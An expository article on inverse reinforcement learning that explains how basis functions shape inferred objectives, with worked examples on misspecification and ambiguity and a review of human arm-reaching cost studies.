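# Choosing the basis functions of an inferred objective, and what is lost by doing without them

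## How an objective is inferred from behaviour, and what a basis function does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. The analyst has a record of the behaviour, such as the routes a taxi driver took, and a model of which options the agent had and what each would have led to. The task is to find an objective under which the behaviour makes sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead specifies a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

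Control theorists call the same problem inverse optimal control (IOC). They usually study continuous motion, such as the movement of an arm, and describe the agent as minimising a cost rather than maximising a reward. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reserves the name IOC for methods that learn a rule from situations to actions, but many authors use IOC and IRL as synonyms.

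One reason to infer an objective is that people often cannot write it down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could say with confidence how much each of these counts against the others. It is easier to show someone how to drive than to specify those weights.

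In the driving example, Abbeel and Ng could list the quantities in the objective but could not give their weights. Most IRL methods take the shortcut of starting from such a list. They assume that the objective is a weighted sum of these quantities and use the behaviour to estimate the weights. Each quantity is a basis function, also called a feature. Whoever draws up the list decides, before looking at any behaviour, which objectives the method can find.

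### The weighted sum

The usual model of the situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The reward is the unknown part, and the linear model gives it the form

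R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φ₁ to φ_k are the basis functions, each turning a state s into a number, and w₁ to w_k are the weights. In the driving case, φ₁ might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might equal 1 in the middle lane. A sensible driver would then have a large negative w₁ and a small positive w₂. The span of the basis is the set of rewards that some choice of weights can produce.

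The linear form has a convenient consequence. The value of a policy π is the total discounted reward that it earns on average, and since the weights are the same in every state and at every moment, they come out of the sum:

E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t) | π] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t) | π] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of the policy π. It has one entry for each basis function, which is the discounted total of that quantity the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. So a learner can do as well as an expert without knowing what the expert values, as long as it matches the expert's μ and the true reward lies in the span of the basis functions.

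Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this fact. It starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. When the widest margin falls below a tolerance ε, some policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the weights found along the way may not be the expert's, so they guarantee the policy's performance but not that the algorithm recovers what the expert wanted.

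Human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and for noisy behaviour the most influential model has been that of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It makes a trajectory τ (a whole sequence of states and actions) exponentially more probable the higher its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(w·φ(τ)),

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the trajectory. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. The name comes from the derivation. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the average feature counts in the data, and this one has the greatest entropy among them, which means that it expresses no preference beyond what the counts require. To fit the weights, the method compares the feature counts in the data with the counts that the model currently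 expects, shifts each weight in the direction of the difference, and stops when the two agree.

The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and his coauthors used an approximation. A later version replaced it because, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the original entropy also counts randomness that comes from the world, which biases the model towards risk-seeking. They add that the later version is nearly the same as the model economists had long used to estimate preferences from sequences of choices.

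The margin method and the maximum-entropy method both represent behaviour by its feature counts. A quantity absent from φ has no entry in μ, so if two policies differ only in that quantity, both methods treat them as equally good.

### The basis as an input in the founding papers

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the first IRL algorithms. For small problems with a finite number of states, it uses no basis functions and solves for a table that gives each state its own reward. A table becomes impractical when there are very many states or infinitely many, so for those problems the paper writes the reward as a weighted sum of basis functions.

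One of their tests was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, describes the inferred reward as a function of position alone, built from 26 Gaussian-shaped basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred at different points along the track. The algorithm recovered a reward with the structure of the true one.

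With enough bumps, a weighted sum can follow almost any smooth curve over position, so using them assumes little about how the reward varies with position. Leaving out velocity is a much stronger assumption, but it did no harm because the true reward happens not to depend on velocity. If the car had also been penalised for speed, no weighting of the 26 bumps could have expressed that penalty.

Ng and Russell's method partly allows for this. The web summary *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that a linear form may be unable to express a reward that makes the expert's action best everywhere, so the optimisation permits violations but penalises them. When the expert's action comes out behind, the shortfall counts twice as much as a lead of the same size would. The procedure therefore returns an answer even when the basis is wrong.

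Abbeel and Ng state in their abstract that they assume the reward is a linear combination of "known features". In their first experiment, they divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square blocks and gave the algorithm one feature per block, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside. They then generated the true reward by drawing random weights, most of them zero, for those same 64 features, which guaranteed that the true reward lay in their span. The experiment was therefore a fair test of how well the algorithm learns from a limited number of demonstrations, but it could not test the choice of features.

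If the true reward lies outside the span of the basis functions, it can be written as w*·φ(s) plus a residual ε(s). The learned policy then falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the residual's largest magnitude in any state. This bound is reassuring when the residual is small, but computing the residual requires the true reward, which is what IRL is meant to infer.

With real data, the list depends on what the analyst can measure. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors. Their road data included none of these directly, but it did include road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn at each junction, so they described every route by 22 counts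 based on these attributes. On trips not used to fit the model, its most probable route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took.

A rival model that considered only travel time, and so always predicted the fastest route, reached 72.38%. The difference is statistically significant and may well be useful for recommending routes, but it is weak evidence about what the drivers cared about. A basis of one term and a basis of 22 scored within seven percentage points of each other, and neither score shows whether the remaining errors come from noise in the drivers' choices or from considerations missing from both bases.

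Putting everything measurable on the list would give the method more ways to explain the same behaviour. It would also require more data, although how much more depends on the method. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations that suffices for a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of features, k. Ziebart and his coauthors give a bound for their own method in which the error grows only with the logarithm of k.

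### A walker who avoids the sun

An invented example shows how a wrong basis can fit. A man walks to work, and his true cost is the length of the route in kilometres plus the number of kilometres in the sun. On the first day he chooses between routes A and B, and on a later day between routes D and E. The analyst does not think of the sun and gives the inference method a basis of two terms, length and climb.

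| Route | Length (km) | Climb (m) | In the sun (km) | True cost | Inferred cost, at 0.02 km per metre climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.4 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| E | 1.2 | 50 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

He takes B. If each kilometre of length counts as one and each metre of climb counts as c extra kilometres, then B is at least as good as A when 1.4 + 20c ≤ 1.0 + 60c, which holds for every c of 0.01 or more. The analyst concludes that this man will walk an extra 400 metres to avoid 40 metres of climbing. This explanation fits his choice perfectly and is easy to believe.

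On the later day, he chooses between D and E and takes E, which is longer and has a hill, because it is entirely in the shade. The inferred cost function predicts D, since with c at 0.01 or above the cost is at least 1.7 for E and 1.0 for D. The climb term could stand in for the missing sun term on the first day, when the shady route was also the flatter one, but not on the later day, when the shady route was the hilly one.

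If the weight on length is fixed at 1, no weight c on climb explains both of the man's choices. Preferring E to D requires 1.2 + 50c ≤ 1.0, so c would have to be −0.004 or lower, which contradicts the first choice. A careful analyst would take this as a sign that something is missing from the basis. But the general linear model leaves the weight on length free as well. Because the man took the longer route both times, the basis can explain both choices by giving length a negative cost and climb no cost, as if he enjoyed long walks. That explanation would also fail if he were offered two flat, shady routes of different lengths, because he would take the shorter one.

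The maximum-entropy model does not prevent this error. If both weights start at zero, A and B are equally probable. The average climb under the model is then 40 metres, compared with 20 in the data, so the first update penalises climbing. The average length is 1.2 kilometres under the model and 1.4 in the data, so the same update rewards length. No basis function counts sun, so there is no weight for it to update.

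A good fit to observed behaviour therefore does not validate a basis. A basis is misspecified if its span leaves out the true objective, but it can still fit if one of its terms varies with whatever is missing. Observations in which that term and the missing quantity do not vary together can reveal the problem, but an analyst who has not thought of the sun has no particular reason to look for them.

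### Ambiguity, which remains when the basis is right

Now suppose the analyst has the correct terms, length and sun, and has to find s, the penalty for a kilometre in the sun. Choosing B over A requires s to be at least 0.5, and choosing E over D requires it to be at least 0.2. Any value from 0.5 upwards explains both choices, although the true value is 1. Many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, which is called ambiguity of the reward.

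Here another observation does help. Suppose the man can choose between route F, which is 1.0 km long with half of it in the sun, and route G, which is 1.4 km long and all in the shade. Someone with s at 0.6 would take F. He takes G, so his s must be at least 0.8. Observing more choices can narrow down the true value of s, but it cannot make a weighted sum of length and climb represent sunshine.

Some ambiguity survives any amount of data from the same environment. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere. Under it every policy is optimal, so it explains any behaviour at all, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, points out, it is always a possible solution. For finite problems Ng and Russell derived the exact condition that a reward must meet for an observed policy to be optimal. Where the policy takes action a₁ in every state, the condition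 is

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ⪰ 0 for every other action a.

R lists the reward of each state, each P holds the transition probabilities under one action, I is the identity matrix, and ⪰ means that every entry of the result is zero or more. The inequality means that switching to another action for one step and then returning to the policy never brings a gain. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this trivially, and many other rewards also satisfy it. The paper chooses among them by favouring rewards that separate the expert's action from the next best one by a wide gap and rewards that are zero in most states. These preferences are reasonable but don't come from the data.

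Rawat and Rust describe a more troublesome family of alternatives. For any function h of the state, adding the discounted expected value of h in the next state to the reward of each action, and subtracting the value of h in the present state, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. If the transition probabilities change, however, different actions can be optimal under the original and altered rewards. An even simpler alternative is to use the logarithm of the probability with which the agent chooses each action as the reward. In the probabilistic models, this reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly but only describes it. An analyst can therefore fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still wrongly predict what the agent will do after a road closes.

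One remedy that Rawat and Rust report is to watch the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, which determines the reward up to a constant. A much more common remedy is to assume that the reward has a known form with few parameters, as one does by choosing a short basis. This rules out most of the altered rewards, because they do not lie in the span of the basis.

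A shorter list of basis functions reduces ambiguity but makes misspecification more likely. If the inference gives a unique objective, that may be partly because the basis could express few alternatives, and not only because of how the agent behaved.

### When the target is human values

For a taxi company, a wrong basis means some bad route predictions. AI safety researchers have worried about a more ambitious use of IRL. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who first posed the IRL problem, has proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values, which much more capable systems would then act on. Misspecification arguably matters especially here because nobody observes values directly. The algorithm learns from actions and is scored on how well it predicts them, so if its model of the person is wrong, the values that predict best may not be the person's values.

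For example, a person might spend 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it may well score lower, so choosing by predictive accuracy can select the model with the wrong values. As soon as a shortcut to the goal appears, that model wrongly predicts that the person will continue the boring work.

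In many cases, richer data would probably distinguish somebody who works towards a goal from somebody who enjoys the work, because they do it differently. But the data must record the difference, and the model must have the basis function it needs to express that difference.

Even with the right basis functions, the inferred objective can be wrong if the model of how people decide is wrong. Suppose Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last. After she has waited six days, an IRL model that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for a tendency to overweight immediate drawbacks never assigns this a high probability. Both models include the same term for finishing the task but infer different weights for it, so a correct list of basis functions is necessary but not sufficient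 for inferring values from behaviour.

Accurate prediction also cannot always settle whether an inferred objective is right. Bob smokes, and would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behaviour in a great many hypothetical situations, but it may still be false. People who judge it false draw on what they know about addiction, which is not in the record of Bob's actions. A further choice between two routes exposed the error in the walker's basis, but observing more of Bob's choices might never expose the error in his case.

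How much errors in the basis matter depends on how the inferred objective will be used. Abbeel and Ng needed only a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, so small errors in the basis have a limited effect. A system that strongly optimises an inferred objective in situations very different from the demonstrations needs the objective itself to be right.

### Doing without the list, and what "interpretable" can mean

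Rawat and Rust, reviewing the early methods, remark that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about". An obvious answer is to use a non-parametric reward, whose form does not come from a finite list of terms chosen in advance. For example, Levine, Popović and Koltun replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. A neural network is strictly speaking parametric, since it has a finite number of weights, fixed before training, but it serves the same purpose here because those weights do not stand for quantities named beforehand. In both cases the analyst still chooses what information about the state goes in, so a reward that takes only length and climb as inputs will miss the sun however flexible it is.

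Critics usually complain that such rewards are hard to interpret. "Interpret" can refer to several abilities, and having one does not always mean having the others.

A person may be able to understand the objective by reading its terms and weights. Ziebart and colleagues could express their learned weights in seconds, so that each kind of turn was equivalent to some amount of driving time and every road segment added a fixed 1.4 seconds. Anyone can understand and dispute weights like these. But a linear objective is not always this easy to read. The weight on one of the mountain car's 26 bumps means little by itself, and one has to plot the whole sum against position to interpret it.

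People also want to know what the agent will do in a new situation. The walker's inferred cost was easy to read, but it got the second pair of routes wrong. Conversely, Rawat and Rust describe a route model for Google Maps that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, but its 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, are too many for anyone to read as a list of trade-offs.

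Finally, someone may want to compare the inferred objective with an intended one, to check whether a machine or a person is pursuing what they should. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring how much value, by the true reward, is lost by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward. Subtracting one reward from the other works poorly because, as they note, rescaling a reward or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal behaviour, while two rewards that differ in only a few states can produce very different behaviour. Measuring the lost value requires the true reward in a form that a computer can evaluate, which is hardly ever available outside tests where the experimenters set it themselves.

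In other cases the intended objective exists only in somebody's head, so a person has to look at the inferred objective and judge whether it matches. A short list of named terms makes this easier. Someone who knows the town can look at "length and climb" and notice that shade is missing.

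## A basis chosen by researchers: the costs behind human arm movements

A person reaching for a light switch could move the hand along infinitely many paths and divide the work between shoulder and elbow in infinitely many ways, but people reach in much the same way every time. The hand usually takes a fairly direct path, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. Since the 1980s, motor control researchers have tried to explain such regularities by supposing that the nervous system picks the movement with the lowest cost. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) reviews the main proposals.

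| Cost | What it measures | The idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand jerk | Squared rate of change of the hand's acceleration | The hand should move smoothly through space |
| Angle acceleration, angle jerk | The same kind of quantity for the joint angles | The joints should move smoothly |
| Torque | Squared turning forces at the joints | The muscles should not pull harder than necessary |
| Torque change | Squared rate of change of those forces | The forces should vary smoothly |
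| Energy | Mechanical work at the joints, counting braking as well as driving | Moving should take little energy |
| Geodesic | Length of the path through the possible arm postures, weighted by kinetic energy | The arm should take the shortest route, given its mass |
| Effort | Size of the neural commands to the muscles | The motor neurons should do little work |
| End-point variance | Scatter of the hand's final position over repeated attempts | Motor commands are noisy, so a good plan limits the damage |

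Researchers proposed most of these costs as rival accounts of the whole movement rather than as terms in a sum, but several of them fit. For movements between two points in the horizontal plane, minimum hand jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all predict nearly straight paths with bell-shaped speed curves. The remaining differences are small compared with the variability of human movement and the simplifications in any model of the arm. When the target is fixed, the cost also has little effect on the predicted movement, because the start, the end and the anatomy of the arm already rule out most movements.

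### Reaching for a bar

Berret and his coauthors suspected that the nervous system combines several costs, and they designed a task for which the candidate costs would predict different movements. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, at 85% of arm's length from the shoulder. They looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip in a single movement. Nobody told them where to touch it. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, which gave 2,000 movements of about 0.7 seconds each. Most people kept to a preferred region of the bar for each posture, and only two behaved erratically.

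The researchers built the basis from eight costs in the literature, all those in the table except end-point variance. They left out end-point variance, one of the best-known hypotheses, because it requires a model with random noise and their method could handle only deterministic models. Its exclusion was not based on any evidence about reaching.

The researchers modelled the arm as two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane, and the objective as a weighted sum of the eight costs with no negative weights. The fitting procedure has two levels. At the lower level, a solver takes one set of weights and computes the movement to the bar that minimizes this sum from each starting posture. At the upper level, a search algorithm compares the position and curvature of the hand's path in these movements with those in the person's average movements. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference,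 and the solver runs again. A single evaluation could take a few minutes, and fitting all 20 people required solving the lower-level problem roughly 10,000 times.

The margin and maximum-entropy methods compare feature counts, whereas this procedure compares the movements themselves. It can therefore detect an error that doesn't correspond to any term in the basis, but it can only adjust the eight weights to correct it.

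The mean error for each person ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm and averaged about 3.6 cm across the 20 people. The hand typically travelled between 30 and 70 cm, so the fit is decent but far from exact. Part of the error may come from the basis, and part may come from the search, which guarantees only a local minimum, though restarts from different weights gave similar answers. *Uncovering optimal strategies in human motion through inverse optimal control* (Bečanović, 2023) develops lower bounds on the error of inverse optimal control. Such bounds would help to separate the two sources, but they apply only to quadratic programs, a simpler class of problem than this one.

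On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost, and joint smoothness, which combines angle acceleration and angle jerk, about 35%. Hand jerk, torque and the geodesic cost each contributed about 8%, but their shares varied erratically from person to person. Effort and torque change contributed almost nothing. For 15 of the 20 people, the inferred objective was essentially a mixture of energy and angle acceleration.

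The method assigned no weight to energy for the two people who touched the bar erratically, and its errors for them were 6.1 and 6.2 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who are optimising something else. That is reasonable, but the largest error was for a third person, and averaging scattered movements may produce a path that no cost fits well.

The researchers then fixed one mixture for everybody, with a weight of 10 on energy and 1 on angle acceleration, and compared it with each cost on its own. The mixture had the smallest area between predicted and measured paths, followed by joint smoothness and energy. But joint smoothness alone predicted where people would touch the bar more accurately, to within about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture, 11 cm for energy and 23 cm for effort.

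The mixture's advantage was in predicting the shape of the hand's path. From the second and third starting postures, people's hands followed slightly concave paths. Minimizing angle acceleration alone predicts strongly convex paths, and minimizing energy alone predicts paths that are too concave. The mixture predicts roughly the right curvature.

This comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the researchers chose its two terms and their ratio after fitting the same movements. But using one fixed ratio for all 20 people allows only modest freedom to fit the data, and the mixture also accurately predicted reaches to known points. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that energy and joint smoothness together describe these reaches better than any of the other seven or eight proposals alone, but it cannot show that they would do better than a cost function the researchers didn't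 consider.

### What a weight means

The fixed mixture weights energy ten times as heavily as acceleration, yet the two contribute similar amounts to the total. The contribution of a term is its weight α times its value C for the predicted movement, as a share of the whole cost:

contribution of term i = α_i C_i / (α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ + … + α₈C₈).

Raw weights don't show what matters most to a person, because they depend on the units. Suppose that a reach takes 6 joules of work and has an integrated squared acceleration of 60 rad²/s³. With weights of 10 and 1, each term comes to 60, or half the total. If the angles are measured in degrees instead of radians, the integrated squared acceleration becomes about 3,283 times as large, since one radian is 57.3 degrees and the acceleration is squared. Its weight has to shrink by the same factor to keep the objective the same. The ratio of the weights is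 then about 32,800 to 1, but the predicted movement and each term's contribution have not changed.

*A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* (Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr, 2018) extended the approach to reaching in three dimensions and required the weights to sum to one. This common convention makes the weights look like percentages, but they depend just as much on the units of the costs unless researchers first rescale the costs to comparable sizes.

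Contributions survive a change of units, but they can still mislead when two terms are correlated. Add angle jerk to the example, and suppose that its value J is exactly 100 times the acceleration value A in every possible movement. Then

α_A A + α_J J = (α_A + 100α_J) A,

and only the sum in brackets affects the movement. Weights of 1 on acceleration and 0 on jerk, of 0.5 and 0.005, or of 0 and 0.01 all give the same objective. The contribution of acceleration is 50% with the first pair, 25% with the second and zero with the third. The joint contribution of the two terms is 50% every time.

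Real costs are never exactly proportional, but joint acceleration and joint jerk come close enough to cause the problem. Minimizing either one alone produces a straight path in the space of joint angles. Berret's group therefore drew a conclusion only about "joint smoothness" and not about acceleration or jerk separately. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky had recently studied when such an inference has a unique answer, but only for static problems with linear constraints, so the group had to rely on restarts.

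A term's large contribution also doesn't show that it has much influence on which reach a person chooses. If every possible reach to the bar takes at least 5 of those 6 joules, those 5 joules increase energy's share but cannot affect which reach minimizes the objective. The same applies to acceleration. Better evidence for energy is that when the researchers fitted only the second and third postures, they could not reproduce the concave paths without the energy term.

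### The case for choosing by hand

Nobody has a general rule for drawing up such a list. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Feedforward*, Parsapour (2023) writes that it is "not immediately clear how to select these basis features" and that most researchers identify them by hand for the task they are studying. The passage comes from a review she co-wrote, *Objective learning from human demonstrations* (Lin, Kulic and colleagues, 2021). For example, researchers studying four-finger pressing used total force and the moment of force, while others studying walking used joint torques, the position and speed of the pelvis, the regularity of the steps and the swing of the arms. For human movement in general, the thesis lists four usual types of feature (kinematic, dynamic, geodesic and energy), which it takes from the list that one group assembled for the 2011 reaching study.

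Choosing basis functions with a physical meaning makes the inferred cost easier to interpret. Berret and his coauthors point out that they could have included polynomials to fit the data, but that nobody could then have said what the resulting cost meant. Because they used energy and smoothness, they could ask why people would minimise these two. They suggest that saving energy staves off fatigue and that smooth movement protects muscles and joints from injury. From this they expect that someone jumping as high as possible will give less weight to energy but keep the smoothness, which would have been hard to predict from the coefficients of a polynomial.

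A shared list of costs also lets researchers test old hypotheses on the same movements. Minimum torque change and minimum effort often failed to predict even the direction of the reach, although both had fitted earlier experiments. Because each term is an ordinary function of the arm's motion and the forces on it, standard optimal-control software can compute the movement that any single cost implies. The researchers ran 16,000 such simulations to check the inverse method's results.

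A theory in which the nervous system can combine any costs in any proportions may fit almost anything. Berret's group concede that such a theory "could be unfalsifiable" and answer that the candidate costs should have a biological rationale. This requirement helps, but less than a short list of costs and a fixed ratio between them do, since it is easy to think of a rationale for most of the costs in the table.

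Familiar names can also mislead. The "energy" in this basis is the mechanical work done at two joints. Opposing muscles that pull against each other to steady the arm burn energy without doing any work on it, and the energy term leaves this out because the arm model has no separate opposing muscles. So even if the term fits well, that doesn't by itself show that people minimise the energy their bodies use.

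### Weights that change during the reach

Recent work has kept a list of this kind but let the weights change during a movement. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) divides each reach into sections and gives each section its own weights on seven costs. It uses recordings of two people from the bar experiment.

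Their algorithm is a variant of maximum-entropy IRL. At each step, it searches for weights that make the human movement more probable relative to the last movement it generated, then computes the best movement under those weights. It keeps the new weights only if this movement is closer to the human one in joint angles and joint velocities. For each posture, they fitted the weights to ten reaches by one person, then tested them on that person's ten other reaches and on the second person. The table gives the average error in the joint angles.

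| Sections | Weights per posture | Fitted reaches | Other reaches, same person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.41° | 10.88° | 11.45° |
| 6 | 42 | 6.43° | 7.71° | 7.87° |
| 8 | 56 | 5.60° | 7.02° | 8.19° |

The gain from one section to six also appears on new reaches and on a new person, so it is not just overfitting. Going from six sections to eight improves prediction for the first person but slightly worsens it for the second. The result is preliminary, as the researchers say, because there was only one person to fit and one to test. It is still the cleanest evidence that varying the weights improves prediction, because the algorithm and the list of costs are the same in every row.

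A larger study, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, March 2026), used 15 people and a separate set of weights for each two-sample section of the movement. At the original recording rate of 100 frames per second, a reach of 0.7 seconds would have about 35 sections and therefore 245 weights. With the weights fitted separately for each person and posture, the average error was 9.59°, compared with 15.44° for the fixed weights from 2011.

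That comparison changes several things at once. The 2011 study fitted its weights to the path of the hand, not the joint angles, and used one set for all five postures. In the 2025 study, the new algorithm fitted fixed weights to each posture and reached an error of 10.41° on the reaches used for fitting. That figure comes from a single person, but it suggests that part of the improvement over the 2011 weights does not come from letting the weights vary.

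Mehrdad and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that one time-varying cost function can describe everybody, from every posture. They report an error of 11.17° for it, a reduction of about 27%. But this figure is identical to the error they give for the fifth posture in the separate fits, and the errors they report for the five individual postures average about 12.5°, which makes the reduction closer to 20%. The fit used reaches by all 15 people, so the result doesn't show how well the function would predict somebody new.

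The 2026 study also disagrees with the 2011 study about what people minimise, although both analysed movements from the same experiment. It finds that joint acceleration dominates, torque change contributes in the middle of the reach, and energy matters little. Mehrdad's group suggest that the results differ because the earlier method constrained the weights by fixing one of them at 1. This is not very convincing, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the optimal movement unchanged, and both studies give acceleration a positive weight. Their other explanation is better. With errors as large as 15°, many combinations of costs may fit equally badly, in which case the data cannot single out energy. But a model with 245 weights has a similar problem, since many combinations of weights may fit the data equally well.

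The list of costs also changed. The 2025 paper credits its seven costs to the 2011 study, but only five of them were among the original eight. It drops hand jerk, angle jerk and effort, and adds hand velocity and joint velocity. Its reference for hand velocity is the paper that proposed minimum hand jerk. Without angle jerk, the acceleration term has to account for smoothness that was previously split between the two. The 2026 study measures errors in joint angles rather than the curvature of the hand's path, which was originally the best evidence for the energy cost.

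### Changing aims or a missing term

In both recent studies, the weight on joint acceleration is high at the start and end of the reach and lower in between. Mehrdad's group conclude that the nervous system adjusts its priorities during the movement. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if the priorities were constant and the list of costs lacked a term.

Letting the weights vary is mathematically the same as enlarging the basis. One weight on acceleration that takes 35 values is equivalent to 35 fixed weights on 35 terms, each of which counts acceleration in a single section. These terms depend on time, and many other things change with time during a reach, such as the distance left to the bar. If people always accelerate more cautiously near a target, a fixed cost that depends on distance would describe their behavior. If the basis had no distance term, the inferred cost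 could imitate that one by raising the weight on acceleration late in the movement, much as climb stood in for sun in the walker's inferred cost.

The researchers' interpretation suggests that the missing term could be end-point variance, which was meant to capture accuracy despite noise. They attribute the high weight at the end to the need to stop the hand precisely, and they note that smaller accelerations reduce the noise in motor commands. Neither the eight costs nor the seven include end-point variance. A person who cared equally about accuracy throughout a movement could therefore produce movements that these seven costs match only if their weights change.

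Fitting one set of time-varying weights per person, for all postures together, gives an average error of about 12.5°, the same as fitting one set for everybody. Fitting each posture separately brings the error below 10°, so differences between people seem to matter less than differences between postures. If the seven costs and their time profile described what people minimise, a single profile ought to work about equally well from every posture. Either the separate fits are partly fitting noise, or the list of costs lacks something that depends on posture.

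Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to know what a person is trying to do, or to predict their movements in a different task. It hardly matters for a robot that only has to anticipate where a co-worker's arm is going in the same task. Experimenters could separate the explanations by moving the bar or asking for slower reaches. If priorities follow a schedule, the weights should still vary in the same pattern over the course of the movement. If the weights vary to compensate for distance or accuracy, the pattern should change with the task, and a model with constant weights and the right extra term should predict both the old and new reaches. Neither study ran such a test, and the 2025 paper leaves even the simpler check of removing one cost at a time to future work.

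## Testing whether a given basis could explain the behaviour at all

The reaching study did not determine how much of its error came from the list of costs and how much from the search for weights. Restarting the search cannot settle this, because a failed search does not prove that no good weights exist. A better test would check directly whether any weighting of the listed costs makes the observed behaviour optimal and, if none does, how close the best one comes.

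### The conditions that an optimum has to meet

Suppose that somebody pitches a tent in a field, and an analyst wants to know why she chose that spot. Positions are in hundreds of metres, with x₁ running east and x₂ running north. The analyst offers two costs. One grows with distance from the gate at (0, 0). The other grows with distance from the tap at (2, 1), and it counts north–south distance more heavily because the ground slopes that way:

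f₁(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²)

f₂(x) = ½[(x₁ − 2)² + 4(x₂ − 1)²].

The objective is (1 − a)f₁ + a f₂, where a lies between 0 and 1.

At the lowest point of a smooth function, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, which collects the slopes, is (x₁, x₂) for f₁ and (x₁ − 2, 4(x₂ − 1)) for f₂. If the tent stands at (1, 0.8), the two gradients are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). With equal weights they add to zero, so a = 0.5 explains the choice perfectly.

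If the tent stands at (1.5, 0), the gradients are (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, −4), and no weights between 0 and 1 cancel them. Only f₂ has a north–south slope there, so its weight would have to be zero, and then nothing would balance f₁. Moving the tent north-west to (1.3, 0.2) would lower both costs, f₁ from 1.125 to 0.865 and f₂ from 2.125 to 1.525, so the camper either made a mistake or cared about something besides the gate and the tap. In general, when the costs are convex (bowl-shaped) and there are no constraints, a basis can explain a choice if and only if no small move would reduce every cost in it at once.

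Constraints complicate this. If a fence keeps her south of x₂ = 0.5, she may camp right beside it even though the cost would go on falling on the other side. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions cover such cases. For an objective Σ wᵢfᵢ with equality constraints hⱼ(x) = 0 and inequality constraints gₖ(x) ≤ 0, an optimum y has to obey the constraints and satisfy

Σ wᵢ∇fᵢ(y) + Σ λⱼ∇hⱼ(y) + Σ μₖ∇gₖ(y) = 0, with μₖ ≥ 0 and μₖgₖ(y) = 0.

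The multipliers λ and μ measure how strongly each constraint counteracts the slope. The last condition means that an inequality can do this only when y is on its boundary, so a fence that y doesn't touch can't help explain y. With the fence at x₂ = 0.5, the point (1.5, 0.5) is optimal for a = 0.75, because the east–west slopes cancel and a multiplier of 1.375 on the fence balances the remaining north–south slope. Without the fence, no weighting would explain that point.

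Under mild technical assumptions, every local optimum meets the KKT conditions. If the costs and the set of allowed points are convex, any point that meets the conditions is a global optimum. Otherwise, such a point may be a saddle point or a maximum.

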